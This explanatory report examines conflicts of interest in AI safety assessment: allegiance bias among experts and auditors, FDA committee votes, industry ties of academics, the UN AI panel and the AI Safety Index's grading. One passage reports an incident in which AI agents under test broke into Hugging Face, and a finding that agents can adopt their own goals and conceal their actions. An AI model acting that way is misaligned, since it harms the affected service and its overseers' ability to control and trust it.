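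The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the gap averaged about three points on a 40-point scale. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

To see what this could mean in court, the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3% of the time. The effect was weaker on the second instrument, the Static-99, which requires less subjective judgment, according to Palo Alto University.

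Not every expert showed the bias, and neither experience nor specialty predicted who would. The experts were also poor judges of who was at risk. When Murrie asked them who was most vulnerable to the bias, public employees tended to name private practitioners, and older experts tended to name younger ones.

Random assignment makes this experiment the strongest evidence that being hired by one side can itself change an expert's judgment. The size of the effect outside the experiment is less certain. Real experts may work with the same lawyers for years, which could strengthen their loyalty, but they also expect to be cross-examined, which could limit it.

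Another set of experiments tested whether people can set a loyalty aside when they have a reason to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, began by giving 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined that an outside investor had hired them.

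The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had reason to be wary of appearing biased. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". A second measure, the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items, showed an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

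In the second experiment, 112 paid volunteers each played the buyer of a company, the seller or an adviser to one of them. After giving their clients advice, the 56 advisers privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

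The advisers knew their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Those working for buyers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the panel's. People who are unaware of most of their bias cannot correct for it, even if they sincerely try.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. These differences did not significantly affect the private estimates, and even the advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their clients. Those hoping for future business were less likely than the others to endorse a client's valuation unchanged (17% against about half), but two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have made it more extreme.

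Evaluators who rely on a ban on outcome-based pay may still be biased, since simply working for one side may be enough to cause bias. But the experiment is weak evidence that the form of payment doesn't matter, because the sums were small and each combination of role and pay had only about nine advisers, too few to detect a modest difference. A third experiment, in which every adviser received a flat fee, found a similar gap between the two sides but no significant effect of letting advisers get to know their clients first.

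The volunteers in these two experiments were playing roles and could not be punished for a bad estimate. They may also have wanted their private figures to match the advice they had just given, a motive that real auditors share and have more reason to act on.

Experts can favour a test as well as a client. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) covers studies of tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The correlation between a tool's scores and later offences averaged 0.37 in studies by the tool's developers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. This may be relevant to AI, where the people who build a safety test often report how well it works.

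### Votes on drug committees

The closest parallel to an expert panel on AI safety is probably an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These committees consist mainly of outside scientists, many of them academics, who vote on questions such as whether a drug should be approved. Members sometimes have financial ties to the drug's manufacturer.

In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the results as probabilities of voting for the company, which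 were 52% for members in general, 63% for those with an exclusive tie, and 84% for those on its advisory board.

Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from members with none. Their odds ratio of 1.16 is compatible with either no effect or a small one. Members who had received speaking or consulting fees from both sides were even less likely to favour the company, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). Opposing interests may cancel out, or someone with several clients may not much mind losing one.

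Pham-Kanter could not assign the ties at random. A company is likely to invite scientists who already think well of its drugs onto its advisory board, so some of those scientists might have voted for the drug anyway, which could explain part of the very high figure for advisory boards. Two earlier studies, one of them smaller, had found no statistically significant link, which shows that detecting an effect of this kind can take a lot of data.

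A biased vote doesn't necessarily change the result. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes a study by the legal scholars Joseph Golec and James Cooper that compared FDA advisory committees' votes with investors' expectations, inferred from share prices. Committees with conflicted members produced only 42% of the surprise approvals, although they made up most of the sample. They voted for approval 70.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for committees without conflicts.

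A rough calculation helps reconcile the two studies. If two members of a 15-person committee have ties only to the company, raising each one's chance of voting yes from 52% to 63% adds about a fifth of a yes vote on average, which would rarely swing a decision.

However, share prices are a doubtful benchmark, because a biased vote might not have surprised investors who knew about a member's ties. The overall approval rates also combine ties that favoured the drug with ties that did not. Committees recommended approval 80% of the time when the ties favoured the drug and 67.7% of the time when they didn't. The FDA went on to approve 90% of the drugs that the ties favoured, so those drugs may have been better.

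The FDA has adopted policies to curb conflicts of interest among the scientific members of its committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) argues that the agency has paid less attention to members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom are active in advocacy groups partly funded by drug companies. Some AI evaluators have a similarly indirect tie to AI companies through donations from those companies' employees.

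### What carries over to AI

Given this evidence, AI assessors with ties to a company are likely to judge it somewhat more favorably, on average, than assessors without them. This difference could be larger in AI than in some of these fields, because AI safety has few settled standards, so assessors must rely heavily on judgment. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how sponsorship affects the findings of AI safety assessments.

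The nearest comparison comes from medical software. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a review of AI tools that look for broken bones in medical images, compared studies with and without industry funding. The tools caught 94% of fractures in the four industry-funded studies and 89% in the 11 others, but they correctly cleared 86% of unbroken bones in the industry-funded studies and 90% in the others. The margins of error overlap, so the review offers no clear evidence that industry-funded studies report better or worse results.

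*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded papers attract more citations and increasingly cite one another, but it did not test whether their findings favour the funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language technology, but its evidence of bias comes from medicine and nutrition. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade the independence of auditors of AI agents, but tests it on a mathematical model, without data from real audits.

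AI assessments often leave out the information that medical researchers use to sort their trials. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators publish a standard summary of each assessment, including how the developer paid them, what their contract restricted and whether any incentive could have biased the result. With enough of these summaries, researchers could compare paid and unpaid assessments much as medical researchers compare drug trials.

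*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) identified 20 sources in which a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models. Rerunning those tests could show whether the reported scores favor the developers' own models.

Even with better records, the effect of financial ties would be harder to study in AI than in medicine. Pham-Kanter studied more than a thousand voters, many of them without financial ties, while AI has only a handful of frontier companies and very few assessors without such ties.

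Because there are so few AI companies, it is also risky to assume that the FDA finding about multiple ties applies to AI assessments. METR, for example, receives free tokens from several competing developers. Their competing interests might offset each other when METR compares their models, but they would not on a question where the developers all want the same answer, such as whether frontier models in general are safe enough to release.

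AI also has no equivalent of a bond default. If an assessor calls a model safe and nothing goes wrong for a year, the assessor may have been right or the company lucky. Nobody wants to wait for the worst outcomes that assessors worry about, so researchers cannot easily find out whether a lenient assessment was wrong.

An experiment like Murrie's would avoid that problem, because it needs no correct answer. Researchers could give evaluators the same file of test results and tell a random half that the developer had hired them and the rest that a government had. Any consistent difference between the two groups' assessments would be an effect of the supposed client. Economists have run a field experiment on the incentives of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In AI, the difficulty would be finding a hundred or so qualified evaluators who don't know one another well enough to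 discover the deception.

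## Why are academics asked to judge AI companies, and how independent of the industry are they?

Anyone looking for assessors without a client would naturally try the universities, which employ many of the people who understand AI and have no frontier models to sell. The argument for asking academics to judge AI companies has five premises:

1. Universities pay academics' salaries, and tenure protects many professors from dismissal, so a company cannot punish a harsh judgement by ending a contract.
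2. Academics depend on their reputation among other researchers, who would think less of someone who softened a finding to please a company.
3. They have the expertise to follow the evidence.
4. They can publish their conclusions without a company's permission.
5. The public trusts them more than it trusts the companies.

If all of these hold, a panel of academics should reach an informed judgement free of company influence, and people should believe it. A professor who wants nothing from the company can write a harsh report without the risk of losing repeat business that an evaluation firm faces, but many professors in AI do want something from the companies.

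### Salary, expertise and the freedom to publish

Universities usually pay professors' salaries but not the costs of their research. Work on frontier AI can also require a lot of computing power and access to models that companies keep private. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, wrote in its first report that computing infrastructure, evaluation expertise and data are "concentrated where AI is built". Academics can do a good deal with open-weight models, but they can't use them to assess how well OpenAI or Anthropic guards a model that outsiders can't download.

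Companies directly fund a fairly small share of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* found that large technology companies funded 10% of the papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Their share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and public and non-profit institutions were the main funders. These figures may miss other forms of support, such as computing credits or early access to a model.

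Tenure protects fewer academics than the argument implies. On the United Nations' *Panel Members* list for its AI panel, at least four of the 40 experts are assistant professors, a rank that usually comes before tenure. Others have two employers, so the title "professor" doesn't show who pays most of their income. Silvio Savarese is a professor at Stanford and chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. Román Orús is a physics professor in Spain and holds a senior post at Multiverse Computing, a company he co-founded.

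Even a tenured professor with no company income has students, and some of them will want jobs at the companies under assessment. A professor who publicly criticises one of those companies may worry about hurting the students' chances of being hired there, whether or not the criticism would affect hiring decisions.

Freedom to publish is of limited use if researchers can't gather the evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites Facebook's October 2020 threat against the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that collected the political advertisements volunteers saw on the site. Facebook couldn't control what the university published, but it could make the data harder to get.

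Of the reasons for using academic panels, expertise conflicts most with independence, because many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them at a frontier company. In May 2025, while governments were negotiating the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* recommended a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN chose a broader membership that includes company employees.

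### Counting the ties

Reputation among peers is a weaker safeguard if the peers also have ties to the industry, and the public may lose trust if it discovers undisclosed ties. Researchers have therefore tried to count these ties.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is an early comparison of technology companies' support for AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's support for health research. American tobacco companies set up a research council that by 1986 boasted of giving more than $130 million to independent scientists, who had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's health effects. The people in charge of the funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

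Tobacco money also gave companies leverage over universities. Imperial Tobacco withdrew its support for an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked at who sponsored and organised AI conferences. Their list of 14 "Big Tech" companies included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least two of these had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, every year since 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked for, or had recently worked for, one of the listed companies. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

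These counts show that the companies were present, but not that any workshop treated them leniently. AI companies employed many of the people qualified to organise one. Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove that the companies intended to influence academics, since the tobacco industry's motives came out only through litigation. They also noted that Google had itself questioned a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, had paid for it.

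Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a much more detailed count in their January 2026 study of social media research. They took 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and checked the records of all 1,210 authors. The share of papers with a tie to industry depends heavily on what counts as a tie.

| What counts as a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft | Share of papers |
|---|---|
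| At least one author works for the industry | 8% |
| The authors declare a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie appears anywhere in the article | 20% |
| Public data show a recent tie for at least one author | 49% |
| An author or the academic editor has a recent tie | 66% |
| An author, editor or peer reviewer has a recent tie (estimate) | 80% |

The 49% figure uses a broad definition of a tie. It includes authors who had co-written a paper with a company's employees in the previous three to five years, the most common kind of tie. It also counts funding from any of the four companies, even if the paper was about a rival's platform. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it is based on 82 reviewers who let the journals name them. About 30% of those reviewers had ties.

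The researchers probably also missed a lot of funding. When they compared editors' CVs with public data, the data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Journal readers would have learned of fewer than half of these ties. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's rules. Discovering such ties can damage trust even in sound work. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias may undermine a panel's report however competent its members are.

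The figures for individual researchers are more encouraging. Only 21% of the authors had a detectable tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of total years of company support. Someone assembling a panel could find plenty of people without ties.

Panels usually want eminent members, which makes industry ties harder to avoid. Authors with three or more papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. This may be partly because people who write more papers have more co-authors, and so more chances to have worked with a company's employee. Still, anyone who fills a panel with the most published researchers in such a field will tend to pick people with ties.

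Those eminent researchers also help to decide whose work the journals accept. About 34% of the academic editors had an industry tie, compared with 21% of authors. Of the papers handled by editors with ties, 11% came from the editors' own recent co-authors. The study found no editor without ties who handled a recent co-author's paper. The 11% was only about half a dozen papers, and the study does not show that any of them was weak. But a young researcher who wants to publish in these journals has some reason to care what colleagues with industry ties think.

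Social media research is a reasonable comparison for AI safety research because both fields depend on companies for access, and Google, Meta and Microsoft are prominent in both. The percentages may not carry over, because AI researchers can download open-weight models, which have no equivalent for platforms like Facebook.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

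Most members of the UN's AI panel are academics. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The UN's list includes members at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. It also includes a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, who now runs a Chinese research laboratory.

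Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from governments, but widely agreed that it should be protected from large technology companies. He doubts that such protection is possible with four company employees on the panel.

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) would only have encouraged disclosure. The final text also allows no more than two members from any one employer or country. But it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on recusal. Oweke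 points out that governments left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise covers only instructions. A member who works for Google can refuse all of the company's instructions and still depend on it for a salary.

The UN has given the panel more protection from the UN itself. No UN office reviews or approves its findings, and the three staff members who help draft its reports answer to the panel on content.

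The panel needs outside money. In its first report, in July 2026, it thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and said it could not have done its work without their contributions. The panel's founding resolution had invited private donations on condition that they be made public.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published on the website Tech Policy Press, that naming donors was not enough. The report didn't give the amounts, separate money from help in kind or state any conditions, and it included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted the panel to publish each member's interests, as the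 European Medicines Agency does for its experts in a searchable database, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers for its claims about what AI can do, despite warning about companies assessing their own models. Academics who take no money from AI companies can still depend on them for evidence.

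The critics have ties too, but readers can take them into account because the critics' article discloses them. Virginia Dignum served with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which had recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

Ressa had already answered some of these concerns at a General Assembly briefing in June, where Pakistan's delegate asked for safeguards because of large technology companies' role in AI research. She said the pull of an industry-funded field "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). She listed four protections: the balance of members by discipline, gender and region, their service as individuals, collective drafting, and continued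 contact with every region.

Of these, collective drafting seems the most useful against company influence. Ressa said that any member could challenge the wording, add evidence or refuse to support a statement, so a member who tried to protect an employer would have to overcome the others' objections. But the same procedure gives that member a chance to weaken a sentence, because if one person keeps objecting, the others may accept milder wording so that they can finish. A conflicted member of an FDA committee, by contrast, has one vote among many.

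Ressa acknowledged that agreement among 40 people pulls a report towards the centre, and described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report claims only "broad consensus", so no member had a veto. Ressa said that dissent "stays visible", but Tucker and colleagues complained that the published report played down disagreements.

Conflicts of interest became more important in September, when the panel judged an incident at a particular company. Its brief covered the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which METR had also investigated. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

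Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, each employ a panel member. Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, employs another. Readers could reasonably ask whether those three members worked on the brief. The findings give little sign that anyone was protecting the industry, because the criticism of training methods applies well beyond OpenAI, but we can't tell from them whether a panel without company employees would have been more critical.

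On the day the brief came out, a reporter asked panel members about recent warnings that AI could kill everyone, particularly one from a former Anthropic employee. A research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July had given a similar warning. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joëlle Barral, the Google DeepMind executive on the panel, as replying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her answer is poor evidence that her employer influenced her to play down the dangers of its product, because Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for frontier companies, also called for calmer discussion.

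Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is not the same as admitting bias.

The kind of financing partly determines how serious such a tie is. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic gains if the company does well, while someone who donated to OpenAI in its early years as a charity may have no financial stake in it now. The members may have declared these ties to the UN, whose rules require them to declare any conflict of interest, but the public learned of them from a journalist.

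### Two other ways to set up a panel

The International AI Safety Report gave its writers full discretion over the content, while governments nominated members of a separate advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* shows that many panel members were officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI. Governments could also nominate people from companies. The report's 2024 interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, lists Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group for Japan.

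The Safety Report's arrangement lets governments and company employees comment without giving them the final say, whereas UN panel members who work for companies are authors themselves. But the arrangement doesn't prevent the report's writers from having industry ties, so its independence from companies still depends on whom the chair recruits.

The two panels also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has served on the UN panel and represented India on the Safety Report's advisory panel. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI risks. Agreement between the two panels is therefore weaker evidence for a conclusion than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

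The EU is stricter about industry ties. Its scientific panel advises the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks from general-purpose models. Under an EU regulation, panel members should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025). The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

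That standard would rule out the Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce employees on the UN panel. It might also rule out Leslie Teo, who leads development of an open-source language model at AI Singapore, a national programme, because a public body can be a provider too. The standard is less clear about a professor who once co-wrote a paper with Google researchers, the kind of tie Bak-Coleman and colleagues found most often.

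## How does the AI Safety Index panel reach its grades, and would another panel agree?

The AI Safety Index panel has seven reviewers, far fewer than the UN's. None of them works for an AI company, according to their published biographies. Six are academics: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

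The Future of Life Institute convenes the panel and has published four editions of the Index. The latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. Its reviewers graded nine companies. Anthropic did best, with a C+, and three companies failed. The institute also helped determine the grades by choosing what the reviewers would grade, gathering the evidence for them and turning their opinions into a final letter.

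### What the institute decides

The institute picked the nine companies mainly from a leaderboard of the most capable models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

It then set 37 indicators, which are specific things for the reviewers to look at, and sorted them into six domains.

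| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Highest grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before release | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | How the company responds to serious incidents | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether measurable risk thresholds trigger safeguards | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable AI | D+ |
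| Governance and Accountability | 4 | How well the company protects whistleblowers | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ |

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own work. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute lists among its projects, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company can therefore improve its grade a little by cooperating with the institute or backing one of its campaigns.

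The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents but also from benchmark results, news reports and outside research. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. For the first time, the survey included questions about companies' relationships with their outside evaluators, including financial ties and whether an evaluator depended on the company for business. The report concluded that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and gave payments by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to outside testers as one reason.

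The staff condensed all this into grading sheets that run to about 85 pages, with a column for each company. The sheet on biological and chemical weapons describes Anthropic's tests in detail, including the nine biology and two chemistry experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". Each sheet also explains why its indicators matter and which laws are relevant. The reviewers know the field and can look further, but the institute selects the evidence they are given. The institute, in turn, has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

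### What the reviewers decide

The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Each one graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company a single letter grade per domain, from A to F, based on an absolute standard rather than a comparison with the other companies. They could add reasons and recommendations, some of which the report quotes without naming the reviewer.

Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked, so two who agreed on every fact could still give different grades. Suppose both think a company deserves 1.0 for its legal structure, 3.0 for publishing its whistleblowing policy, 3.0 for the quality of the policy and 0 for how it has treated whistleblowers. A reviewer who weights these equally arrives at 1.75, a C-. A reviewer who gives the treatment of whistleblowers 70% of the weight, and each of the others 10%, arrives at 0.7,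 a D-.

A disagreement like this could easily arise over Meta. The report called Meta's policy reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone can say about the company.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which companies, domains and indicators to include | The institute |
| Which evidence goes into the grading sheets | The institute, with material from other research groups |
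| Who sits on the panel and who grades which domain | The institute |
| How much each indicator counts within a domain | Each reviewer |
| The grade for each company in each domain | Each reviewer |
| How much each domain counts in the overall grade | The institute, which counts them equally |
| What the report says about the results | The institute, drawing on reviewers' comments |

The institute says it selected reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". In its account of the method, it doesn't explain what counted as a conflict or how anyone checked. Trager, for example, regularly advises government and industry leaders, according to his biography. This may have no bearing on his grades, but readers can't tell whether he has advised any of the nine companies.

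### From opinions to a letter

Each letter stands for a number on the scale that American universities use, where a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025). The last column shows each company's grade recalculated as the letter nearest to its score.

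| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Published letter | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F | D- |
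| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | – | F | F |

The published letters are consistent with rounding down, where a company gets a C+ only if its score reaches 2.3. The domain grades also suggest this. OpenAI's six grades were C+, C, C+, D+, C and B-, which average 2.10 if each letter is converted to its exact number. Its published score is higher, at 2.28, as expected if the domain grades were rounded down. All nine companies' published scores are higher than the averages of their letters in the same way.

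Two of the report's most prominent findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, depend on rounding grades down, which is a reasonable convention. If grades were rounded to the nearest letter grade instead, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail.

OpenAI's downgrade from a C+ to a C also reflects where the cut-off falls more than how the company performed. Its score fell by 0.03 and ended 0.02 short of a C+. Google DeepMind's fell by more than twice as much, but it kept its C because it started further above the minimum for its grade. The institute itself seems to have had trouble with the distinction, since its report describes OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in one passage and a C in the tables.

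If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, each company's score would be based on 42 grades. Lowering about four of them by one step, such as from a B- to a C+, would produce the entire drop in OpenAI's score. In practice, fewer would be enough, because some reviewers skipped domains and each remaining grade counted for more.

OpenAI's conduct is only one possible reason for such a small change. Two reviewers left after the Winter edition and Trager joined. The institute also added two indicators to Current Harms, on serious incidents and military use. Yet OpenAI's grade in that domain rose from C- to C. Its grades fell in three other domains, rose in Existential Safety and stayed the same in Safety Frameworks.

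The institute's choice of domains affects the grades more than any one reviewer does. Existential Safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade, and every company did badly in it. Without that domain, OpenAI's average would be between 2.39 and 2.48, a C+, and Anthropic's between 2.85 and 2.94, a B-. The institute says it gives the subject its own domain because leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it and many researchers think it urgent. Readers who agree will find the lower grades more informative, but those who mainly want to know whether a company's chatbot is safe for customers may not.

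### Would seven other experts give the same grades?

Even with the same evidence and rules, a different panel of seven experts would probably give somewhat different grades. The size of the difference depends on how much experts disagree, which the standard deviation of their scores would measure.

The institute doesn't publish this figure, so any estimate has to assume one. Suppose reviewers' overall scores for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two steps on the letter scale. The average of seven reviewers then has a standard error, the typical error that comes from the luck of who was on the panel, of

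0.7 / √7 ≈ 0.26

The standard error is 13 times the 0.02 gap that separated OpenAI from a C+. With the same level of disagreement among reviewers, the institute would need 4,900 of them to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

Suppose also that the average score from all suitable experts would be exactly 2.28, and that scores follow a bell curve. A new panel of seven would then have about a 39% chance of giving OpenAI a C and a 41% chance of giving it a C+. It would give a B- or better about 6% of the time and a C- or worse about 14% of the time. A C+ is slightly more likely than a C because it covers a wider range of scores.

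The standard error depends on how much the panelists are assumed to disagree. It would be 0.11 if their grades had a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.38 if the standard deviation were 1.0. Even a standard error of 0.11 is several times too large to distinguish a score of 2.28 from one of 2.30.

Comparisons between companies are more reliable than the grades themselves, because the same reviewers grade every company. A strict reviewer lowers all the scores, which has little effect on the gaps between them. In this invented example, three reviewers disagree widely about how good each company is but agree fairly closely about how much better company A is than company B.

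| Invented reviewer | Company A | Company B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Strict | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Replacing the lenient reviewer with a second strict one would lower A's average to about 1.8 and B's to 1.4, but A's lead would hardly change.

The size of this benefit depends on the correlation between reviewers' scores for the two companies, *r*, which is 1 if a reviewer who is strict on one is always equally strict on the other and 0 if there is no connection. The standard error of the gap is

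*s* × √(2(1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of reviewers. With *s* at 0.7, *n* at 7 and an assumed correlation of 0.8, it comes to about 0.17. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would be more than twice that, and Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta about four times. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind would be less certain. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud would mean nothing.

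Another panel would therefore probably put the same three companies at the top, but might well give them different letter grades. This conclusion accounts only for chance differences in who is on the panel. The institute did not pick its reviewers at random, and a different organizer might choose people who differ from them in some consistent way. Averaging also does not remove a mistake that all seven reviewers share, such as one caused by an error in the grading sheets.

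Only the institute can replace these assumptions with real figures, because it keeps individual grades confidential. There is a good argument for this, since a professor whose students may want jobs at OpenAI can give the company a D more freely if nobody will know. But confidentiality also prevents readers from checking whether one reviewer pulled a grade down or recalculating the scores without a reviewer whose ties worry them. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without names, although with only a few reviewers per domain, people might guess who gave which grade.

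The published comments show some disagreement. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Reviewers could reasonably grade the same company differently, depending on whether they fail it for having no evidence of good practice or give it some credit for having no evidence of bad practice.

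### Why ratings disagree

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, used data from six prominent rating agencies to find out why their ratings differ. They sorted each agency's indicators into a common set of categories, which let them split the disagreement into three parts:

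- Scope is what a rating includes. One agency might count lobbying while another ignores it.
- Measurement is how the agencies assess the same thing. One might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits.
- Weight is how much each category counts towards the total.

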